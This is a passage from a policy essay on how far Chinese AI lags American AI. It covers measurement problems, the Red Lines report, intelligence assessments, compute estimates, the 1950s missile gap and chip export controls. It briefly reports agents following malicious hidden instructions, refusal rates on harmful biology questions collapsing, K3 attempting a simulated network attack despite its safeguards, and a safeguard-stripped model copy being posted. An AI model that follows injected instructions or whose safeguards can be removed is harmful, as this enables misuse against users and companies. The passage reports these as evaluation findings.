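If the measured gap is five months and American developers hold their models back for three months while Chinese developers hold theirs back for one, the true gap is seven months. If a new American rule required two months of testing before release and researchers kept working in the meantime, the measured gap would shrink by two months even though China had gained nothing. Opponents could then cite the smaller gap as evidence against the rule. In a similar case on a smaller scale, the government at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners,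 Fortune reports.

Differences in cost are harder to correct for. Letting a model compute for longer often raises its score, so a comparison is fair only if both models get similar amounts of computation. Axios reported that K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, presumably per token, but on the office-work test K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. CAISI limits the number of tokens a model may use in each of several tests, which partly addresses this problem.

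But even a fair test measures only how good the best Chinese model is. A country's AI capability also depends on how many copies it has the chips to run. In early 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu) said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to serve its users. Its co-founder Tang Jie said the gap with America might be widening.

### Does it matter how far behind China is?

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that American policy should depend on what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are. Remler accepts that they have been roughly three to twelve months behind. But he warns that officials may relax if the lead grows, even while Chinese models become more dangerous, or conclude that China is about to win if it shrinks, without asking what its models can newly do. He would rather set goals such as preventing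 Chinese AI from sustaining certain kinds of autonomous hacking before 2028.

His assessment covers the seven developers he considers China's leaders. (The report's summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance, but the assessment itself has ByteDance.) These are some of his findings about each:

| Developer | Findings in *Red Lines* |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | The Chinese military is buying systems that use its models. It also makes specialised models for audio, images and video. |
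| ByteDance | One release of its Doubao models refused 96 percent of harmful biology questions, a later one 7 percent. |
| DeepSeek | Agents built on its models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. |
| MiniMax | It claims that one of its models did 30 to 50 percent of the work of its own development. |
| Moonshot | K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party talking points in about 25 percent of answers on Chinese politics and history, against 1 to 4 percent for American models. |
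| Tencent | Refusals of harmful biology questions fell from 98 to 6 percent between releases. |
| Zhipu | It has close ties to the Chinese government and has been under American trade restrictions since January 2025. |

The refusal rates later recovered, but only after public tests had exposed the fall. Remler infers that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores rather than building them in from the start. He also found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risks. He thinks the models are good enough for some military intelligence analysis and planning, but not yet for wider use on the battlefield.

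K3 is a good test of his argument. In June he wrote that Chinese models needed human guidance for complicated attacks but might manage without it at some point in 2026. A month later, AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and K3 completed all of it in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven of ten. That is a comfortable American lead by the usual measure, but a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could still threaten a company with a weakly defended network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so a criminal who can't get around those safeguards might find K3 more useful than a better American model.

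The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a built-in attack path and no active defenders. Remler overstates his case when he writes that better Chinese hacking is a greater risk however much American systems improve, because those systems can also help defenders. If an American model finds a flaw first and someone fixes it, the Chinese model can't exploit it. A six-month lead gives defenders up to six months to do this. How much they gain depends on how quickly companies repair their software, and many are slow.

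Some of his evidence was old when he published it. Several findings about DeepSeek concern R1, by then 17 months old, and he relied on American models for comparison because independent tests of Chinese ones were scarce. That scarcity has begun to ease. He complained that AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, and a month later AISI published its estimate of how far Chinese models lag. He also wanted official assessments within 72 hours of a release. Earlier ones had taken weeks or months, but the K3 assessment took seven days and appeared before the planned release of the weights.

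Assessing the China argument requires both the gap in months, to judge whether a rule would be harmful, and tests of what Chinese models can do, to judge whether it would be pointless. In the July tests, K3 could not write the most serious kind of browser exploit, while the best American models did so about half the time. An American rule on models with this ability would not have been pointless at that time, because the best Chinese model tested lacked it. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applies to this ability too, Chinese models will have it within months.

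## What American intelligence says and seeks to learn about Chinese AI

AISI and CAISI can test a Chinese model only once they have access to it, usually after its release. American officials depend on the intelligence agencies to learn what Chinese companies are training now, how many chips they have and what the Chinese government wants from AI. The agencies' main public statement is the Annual Threat Assessment, a report to Congress on dangers to the United States. The March 2026 edition has about a page on AI (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

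The agencies call China "the most capable competitor" and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They write that its large talent pool, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships help it spread AI at home and abroad. In a separate overview of China, they write that Beijing is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. They say that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but that other powers' progress is challenging it. They also call it essential that humans keep control of the machines.

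In the pages on AI and on China, the agencies don't name a single Chinese AI developer or model, give a figure for China's chips or estimate the gap with America. They do give figures on other subjects. On the page where the AI section begins, they count 42 icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet, eight of them nuclear. They also judge China's intentions towards Taiwan, assessing that its leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. But in the same pages they don't say whether China is trying to build superintelligence, or whether it would slow down if America did.

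Secrecy may explain much of this. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views and helped prepare the assessment, offers policymakers more information in classified settings, so the omissions don't prove that the agencies know nothing. But most people who argue about AI rules have only the public version. Sacks could cite its passage on the first-mover advantage, and a supporter of regulation could cite its line about human control. Neither passage helps anyone decide whether America can accept a rule that delays its developers by two months.

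The public assessments have also changed in ways that may have little to do with China. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds that the new assessment gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did but barely mentions disinformation. In 2025, Dawn reported, the agencies still wrote that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas. Defense One notes that the Trump administration and the Republican party had meanwhile dismantled efforts to fight misinformation. This doesn't prove that anyone cut the subject for political reasons, but the assessment may not include everything that worries the analysts.

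### What Congress wants counted

On 7 August 2026 Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require a much more detailed account (AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) lists its sponsors and history). The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* sets out 16 subjects for that account to cover, and the table shows those that matter most for the China argument. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work.

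| Subject | What the report would have to cover |
|---|---|
| AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others | Output in the past year and a forecast for the next, the foundries that make them, their speed and memory, the software for them, their use in other countries |
| Chip plants, including those of SMIC | Monthly capacity, yield, number and origin of the machines |
| Memory chips | The most advanced type in production, yield, monthly capacity |
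| Leading Chinese models | Size, training compute, test results, skill at hacking and biology, ability to speed up AI research, comparison with the best American models |
| Total compute | Chips held by the five best-equipped organisations, location and energy capacity of data centres |
| Foreign compute | Smuggled American chips as a share of China's total, computing power that Chinese companies use remotely |
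| Rules and goals | Legal limits on AI, efforts to prevent loss of control, the Communist Party's aims |

Other subjects include chipmaking equipment, chip design software, public funding and humanoid robots. Some of the bill's requests are very specific, such as the defect rates of Chinese chipmaking machines and the number of tokens that each leading model processes worldwide. For many of these items, an honest report could give only a wide range of estimates.

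The Secretaries of Commerce and State would have to deliver the first report within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then one a year for three years. They would consult the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office. The reports would go to seven committees of Congress, including both intelligence committees, and Commerce and State would have to brief the committees within 90 days of each report.

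The reports would be unclassified but could have a secret annex. Only three items must stay in the open part, and even there the departments could hold back details to protect their sources:

- how many AI chips China's leading companies made in the past year
- how many they will probably make in the next year, and at which foundries
- how far Chinese AI technology has spread to other countries

The comparison between Chinese and American models is not on that list. If the departments put it in the annex, the public debate about the gap would still rely on the published tests.

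Someone in government may already have made the count this bill orders, and the bill tells the departments to reuse existing intelligence reports where they can. But Warner, who complained about the agencies' work after the R1 surprise, sees secret material that most of Congress doesn't, and he would be unlikely to sponsor this bill if the Senate Intelligence Committee were already receiving a satisfactory report. Husted said the package of bills that includes this one would strengthen American understanding of what China is doing, according to IANS (2026). Several agencies probably each have some of the information, and nobody has the job of regularly combining it.

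The House and Senate bills both rely on a department with an interest in the findings. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), an endorsement from an advocacy group, presents the House version as a way to keep export controls effective. That version makes Commerce the only author. The Senate bill asks Commerce and State to assess how well export controls work, but Commerce runs those controls and so has some reason to rate them generously.

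Congress had not passed either version by early December 2026. The Senate bill was still in the Foreign Relations Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5382 (119th)* (2026). In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 47 to 0 for a bill commissioning a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). This was presumably the House version. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three China bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. All three restrict chips or chipmaking equipment, and the report act is not one of them. Unless the act passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law at the end of December, the first report would not be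 due until the end of June 2027.

### Where the information comes from

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images taken over several months show how fast a building goes up, how much cooling equipment surrounds it and how big its electrical substation is. Infrared images can also show waste heat. An analyst can use these images to estimate how much power the site could draw, but cannot tell from them which chips are inside or whether the halls are full.

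Satellite images reveal less about chip plants. They show a plant's size and roughly when it opened, but output depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips. The plant would look the same from orbit whether its yield was 30 percent, giving 180,000 working chips a month, or 60 percent, giving 360,000.

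Records of electricity use help show whether a data centre is running. A site with a 200-megawatt connection that draws only 50 megawatts is either partly empty or idle much of the time. Planning documents sometimes give the size of the connection, but actual consumption is harder to find. Many data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

Governments publish customs statistics, so analysts can see when China's imports of chipmaking machines suddenly rise and which countries they come from. These figures cover only what traders declare, and smugglers either declare nothing or mislabel the goods.

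Chinese public bodies, including parts of the military, also publish notices of what they want to buy. Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence, used such open material for a 2025 study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. It judged that the military had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly. Such material is useful because open weights don't reveal who is using a model. But a purchase notice shows only what an office wanted, which may never have arrived or worked, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in public.

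Published models and papers are the cheapest source of information on Chinese AI and often the best. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and some developers report how many chips they used and for how long. But developers choose what to disclose, and they have reason to exaggerate their abilities if they want investors and to omit any smuggled chips. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, American analysts would lose much of the information they now get free.

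Secret collection can uncover information that companies don't publish. An intercepted message might reveal a training schedule, a shortage of chips or an order from Beijing. But interception yields fragments, encryption blocks a lot of it, and the engineer who wrote the message may be mistaken or boasting. A human source inside a laboratory can explain why the lab abandoned a method and what its managers plan next. But recruiting such sources takes a long time, they usually see only part of the work, and Chinese counterintelligence may be controlling them. Warner's complaint that the agencies had little penetration of Chinese technology companies suggests that, in 2025 at least, the agencies had few such sources.

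### What a data centre could train

Analysts can combine some of this information into an estimate of how large a model a site could train:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

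Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that runs at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

An analyst usually has to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. Each chip might draw 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a 150-megawatt site would hold about 100,000 chips. If the true figure is 1.2 kilowatts, the site holds 125,000 chips, and if it is 2 kilowatts, the site holds 75,000.

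DeepSeek's V3 is a good check on the method because the company published its figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours, enough for about 10^25 operations if each chip performed 10^15 a second, so its chips averaged about a third of that speed. An analyst who knew the chip-hours and assumed the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed would have overestimated the training compute by only about a fifth.

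But that analyst would first have had to find the chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 draw about 3 megawatts, and the 512 that trained R1 draw less than 1. Satellites can't distinguish loads that small from those of ordinary data centres, so they would have given no warning of the models that surprised Washington. Satellite detection works much better for the giant training runs that Amodei expected to matter most.

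Because the formula is a product, an error in any term carries straight through to the result. If there are really 30 percent fewer chips, the site does 30 percent less training. Several errors in the same direction compound:

| Assumption | Chips | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 100,000 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Fewer chips | 70,000 | 40% | 2.2 × 10^26 |
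| Lower utilisation | 100,000 | 25% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Both low | 70,000 | 25% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Both high | 130,000 | 50% | 5.1 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is 3.7 times the lowest. Independent errors often partly cancel, so the typical error is smaller than these extremes suggest. If the chip count is uncertain by 30 percent and utilisation by 25 percent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.30² + 0.25²), or about 39 percent, rather than the 55 percent you get by adding them.

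The extremes still matter for estimating how far behind China is. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a factor of 3.7 equals about eleven months of growth, which is more than most current estimates of the whole gap. The table also assumes that the analyst knows the type of chip. A site full of chips that do half as much work per watt would draw the same 150 megawatts but do half as much training. This is a difficulty in China, where developers use a mixture of American and domestic chips.

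Even a perfect count of the site's chips would show only what the site could train. Its owner might use the chips to serve customers, as Zhipu said it was doing with all its chips, or divide them among hundreds of small experiments. A training run can also fail. And as methods improve, the same number of operations produces a better model every year. If Amodei's guess that training costs fall fourfold each year is right, a laboratory a year ahead in its methods can match a rival with four times its compute.

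### What these methods miss

New methods are the hardest thing to detect from outside, because algorithms don't appear in satellite images or customs records. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, but a developer that kept a discovery secret could make a large advance without any visible change in its chips or power use. An intercepted message or a source in the laboratory might reveal the discovery, but only if somebody in Washington understood the information.

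A count of the chips in China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. An engineer in Beijing can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing any hardware. Washington has become more interested in this route. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House itself added provisions on overseas data centres to one of the chip bills. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has also required licenses for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Intelligence analysts could also learn from the license applications who is renting what, though only when operators apply.

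Outsiders can also only guess how long Chinese developers keep finished models unreleased. Satellite images and customs records don't help, because a finished model is only a set of files.

Intentions are even harder to determine. A purchase of 100,000 chips could support a race to superintelligence or a plan to sell chatbots. China's leaders may not have a settled plan or have decided how they would respond to an American slowdown, and their response could depend on what America offered. Secret documents might show only what they thought at the time of writing. Checking whether China was keeping to an agreement would be a narrower task than predicting what it would do without one.

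Better intelligence can make restraint an acceptable risk even if it doesn't change the best estimate of America's lead. Suppose officials believe that America is seven months ahead but think the lead could be as short as two. A testing rule that delays American developers by three months would then look reckless to a cautious president. If better information rules out any lead shorter than five months, the same rule would leave America at least two months ahead. Better information might also make restraint harder to justify, by showing that the lead really is two months.

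### Combining what the agencies know

Several agencies each collect part of this information. The CIA runs human sources, the National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite images, and the Commerce Department holds the export license records. The National Intelligence Council's job is to combine such information into joint assessments, and it has had a difficult two years.

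In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Her office said they opposed President Trump but gave no examples, according to ABC News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. Collins was one of the agencies' leading authorities on East Asia. The dismissals came a week after the release of a Council memo that contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang.

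Gabbard's office and the CIA were by then feuding. The Miami Herald's *Exclusive-Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, a Reuters report from June 2026, attributes much of the feud to a task force she had set up to eliminate alleged political bias in intelligence. CIA officials thought the task force ignored the normal rules for sharing and declassifying secrets, and her officials accused the CIA of blocking the task force's access to intelligence. The CIA stopped contributing to some of the Council's assessments, including those on the war with Iran. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the Council amid firings and orders for officers to return to their home agencies.

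Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, gave a broader account for Reuters on 3 November. Two officials told them that problems from the feud had persisted after Gabbard resigned in June, and that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, which carries their report, adds that the CIA had been the Council's main author. The CIA kept sharing intelligence and working on some reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own assessments, and the Council slowed its production.

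The agencies dispute parts of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the Council's process, and an official in the Director's office said output was close to "historic trendlines". There are also signs of recovery. Another US official told Reuters that Jay Clayton, who became Director in August, recognises the Council's value. In a version of the story excerpted by Drudge Retort, an intelligence official said the CIA had resumed co-authoring some of the Council's assessments in recent months.

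The Reuters reports focus on Iran and give no example involving Chinese AI, so it is unknown whether the feud damaged work on that subject. The risk is clear, though, because an estimate of Chinese AI needs contributions from so many agencies. Two former officials and a current one also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with White House views, though they didn't say on which topics. The White House has publicly committed itself to winning an AI race, so an analyst who concluded that China was far behind, or would accept mutual limits, might reasonably wonder how the White House would receive that conclusion.

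Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence under President Biden, worries that unless intelligence agencies work together, each official can choose which agency to believe. Officials would have many estimates of Chinese AI to choose from, since even the public estimates of its gap with American AI differ by months.

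## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 and other wrong estimates of a rival

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies also disagreed about how fast a rival was advancing, and most of them were badly wrong. The "missile gap" was the widespread but mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents, much faster than the United States was. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents. In October 2026 two articles compared American fear of Chinese AI to this mistake. But in 1949 American analysts had made the opposite mistake, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came.

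### Forecasting missiles from factories

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American radar and listening posts could follow the test flights, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test range. But the planes had not covered most of the places where the Soviets might station missiles, and the CIA had no source inside the programme. So American intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make.

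*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, describes how the agencies drafted the most important estimate in late 1959. Analysts first judged the pace of the Soviet missile programme from its test flights. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 new flights by July 1959, but there had been only 15 by August, so the panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. The agencies then forecast the number of launchers from the output of assembly plants, assuming one plant for the low end of their range and two for the high end. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and forecast more launchers for later years.

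| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

People sometimes quote a much higher Air Force forecast of 500 Soviet missiles by 1960, as the Azerbaijani news site Minval does in its Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article. The Air Force may have said this in 1957, but in the declassified 1959 estimate it expected only 35 launchers by mid-1960. In their joint estimate of 1957, the agencies defined a substantial force as 500 missiles, and in August 1958 they thought Soviet industry could reach that number in 1961 or 1962.

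Even the lower forecasts were far too high, because nobody in Washington knew that the Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, the SS-6. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. The Soviets put it at one operational site and waited for a smaller missile, the SS-7. Meanwhile they kept testing the SS-6, which looked to American analysts like preparation for wide deployment. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that mass production was under way. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

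There were signs at the time that the estimates were wrong. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. After American missile contractors explained to the CIA what a large deployment involved, Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had found more launch sites, but not why there was no trace of the workers. But the Air Force concluded that American spying was missing the evidence.

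### Who gained from a high number

The Air Force ran America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet missile force was a reason to give it more money. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for the same budget, forecast 200. Self-interest explains the order of these forecasts better than the size of their errors, since even the lowest was more than twice the true number.

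Khrushchev gained too, because he could threaten the West with missiles he didn't have. So did the Democrats who accused President Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences, among them Senators John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. This was a better method, but it looked like an excuse. A week later Johnson's committees questioned the CIA's director about why the method had changed.

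Many people who believed in the missile gap gained nothing from it. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He told The Real News Network that his colleagues took Soviet superiority for granted and thought Eisenhower, who doubted it, was a doddering old man who played too much golf.

Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* is harsher, finding that he consistently mischaracterised the trend. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so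 the issue could have decided the election, as could many others. In 1968 the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* maintained that the agencies' estimates had contributed to the crisis but "did not cause it". The CIA was defending its own work, but politicians certainly contributed to the crisis too.

### Why the satellites did not stop the build-up

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included suspected launch sites. The loss ended U-2 flights over Soviet territory. That August CORONA, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first film. Bird and Bird write that this one mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

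The pictures did not settle the matter at once, because ruling out more launch sites required pictures of every place where one could be. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. That June most of the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. They did not cut the figure to between 10 and 25 until September, when they had much better satellite coverage, and the Air Force still dissented.

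By that time the American build-up had been under way for years. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 had prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In March 1961, six months before the agencies cut their estimate, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later told him in a secretly recorded conversation that the gap had been a "myth".

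Contractors, commanders and members of Congress support programmes of this kind, and Kennedy had just won an election by promising to catch up. There was also a defensible military reason to continue, because Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, and satellites were photographing the first SS-7 sites. Better intelligence did have some effect on spending. Bird and Bird credit the new estimates with making more rational weapons purchases possible in 1962 and 1963.

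### The Soviet bomb of August 1949

In July 1949 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. Three weeks later, on 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave 1953 as the most likely date.

By then other parts of the government knew better. A nuclear explosion splits atoms into radioactive fragments, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. The US Air Force had begun flying aircraft with filter papers through winds from the Soviet Union to catch them. On 3 September, a filter paper from a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter, above the alert threshold of 50. All 111 earlier alerts had had natural causes, but further flights collected much stronger samples.

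Chemists could then work out the age of the debris, because its components decay at different speeds. Half of any molybdenum-99 decays in 2.75 days, and half of any barium-140 in 12.75 days, so five days after an explosion the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 has fallen to about 37 percent of its starting value. If several such pairs give the same date, the debris probably comes from one explosion, because reactor waste is a mixture of different ages. The results gave a date in late August, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

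The analysts had underestimated how quickly the Soviets could get uranium, and they didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned about the American bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The United States had first tested a bomb in July 1945, so its lead lasted about four years, rather than the eight the analysts had thought most likely. The shock also made restraint harder. In October 1949 a panel of scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

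After the missile gap, American analysts underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, according to the nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974). He wrote that these underestimates continued for far longer than the three years or so in which analysts had expected a missile gap. He was attacking what he called the myth that the United States always overestimated its rival. He also noted that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since 1961, so the missile gap did not set off an endless rise in spending.

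### Does the comparison fit AI?

The two October 2026 articles use the missile gap differently. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down are misreading Beijing's capabilities. The Foreign Policy article that Minval summarises accepts that the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. It argues that Washington is measuring the wrong thing, because Beijing cares less about having the best model than about how widely people use its AI.

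According to this article, China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on the platform OpenRouter were Chinese. The article also reports that Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two weeks late because the company was worried about the model's hacking ability. Developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days someone had posted a version without its safeguards. American bills to require an off switch for AI would not help here, because nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

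The point about recall is the strongest part of the argument, and it holds however large the American lead is. The evidence on adoption is weaker, because much of it consists of targets and it isn't clear what the 70 percent would measure. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* against treating China's ambitions as achievements and its resources as useful capabilities. Analysts made the second mistake in 1959, when they estimated the number of Soviet missiles from factory capacity.

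But China's models exist, unlike most of the Soviet missiles in the forecasts, and outsiders have tested many of them. Judging Chinese AI by its resources could lead Washington to underrate it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a factor of 16 amounts to two years of growth. An analyst who could count only chips might therefore have guessed that China was two years behind, repeating the mistake of 1949. 80,000 Hours attributes the smaller gap partly to American help.

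Satellites could finally settle the missile question because launch sites are large and stay in one place, but they can't show what an unreleased AI model can do. A finished ICBM on its launcher is also an immediate threat, whereas The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that an AI lead of a few months means little militarily because armed forces take years to absorb the technology.

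Software is also much easier to copy than missiles. A country that steals the plans for a missile still has to build every one, but a country that steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, is a closer comparison, because stolen information saved the Soviets time, though they still had to make the plutonium. An accurate estimate of the American lead can therefore be out of date within a month.

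The two historical mistakes would have different costs for a policy of restraint. Suppose an American safety rule does an amount of good B, losing the lead would do an amount of harm L, and p is the chance that the lead is too short to survive the rule. The rule is worth adopting if

B > p × L, or p < B / L.

If losing the lead would be five times as bad as the rule is good, officials should adopt the rule only if they think p is below 20 percent. Officials who overestimate China, as their predecessors overestimated the Soviet missile force, may reject a rule that America could adopt without losing the lead, and so forgo its benefit, B. If they underestimate China, as analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb programme, they may adopt the rule and lose the lead, for a net loss of L − B, or 4B, which is four times as bad as the first mistake. But if losing the lead is only one and a half times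 as bad as the rule is good, the first mistake is twice as bad as the second.

An overestimate can also last longer than an underestimate. The Soviet test exposed the 1949 mistake within a month, and DeepSeek's R1 corrected some American views of China in days. The missile gap took four years to disprove, and the fear of a secret Chinese model might never go away. Even a better estimate might not change policy. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America had to be before it could slow down, none of them had a clear answer.

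## Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are Washington's main attempt to lengthen the American lead. They restrict China without slowing American developers, so they appeal to people who disagree about most other AI policy. In September 2026, when Trump was attacking Amodei for wanting to slow AI down, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by NDTV that both men wanted to stop China from catching up. But Washington has rewritten the rules almost every year since 2022, and Chinese developers have kept getting American chips.

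### What the rules measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It covered chips that reached limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. BIS now calls its measure of computing power "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

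The 2022 limits were 4,800 for computing power and 600 gigabytes a second for data exchange. Nvidia kept the H100's computing power, cut its exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of exchange speed and added one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the TPP limit, to do the work of one large chip.

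Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, but the H20 still beat most of what Chinese companies could make in volume. The H20 also reads its memory faster than the H100 does, which matters a lot when a model is answering users, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. Chinese chip designers also need high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips beside an AI processor, and BIS added controls on it in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes.

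In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the flow of chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which it formally repealed in November 2026.

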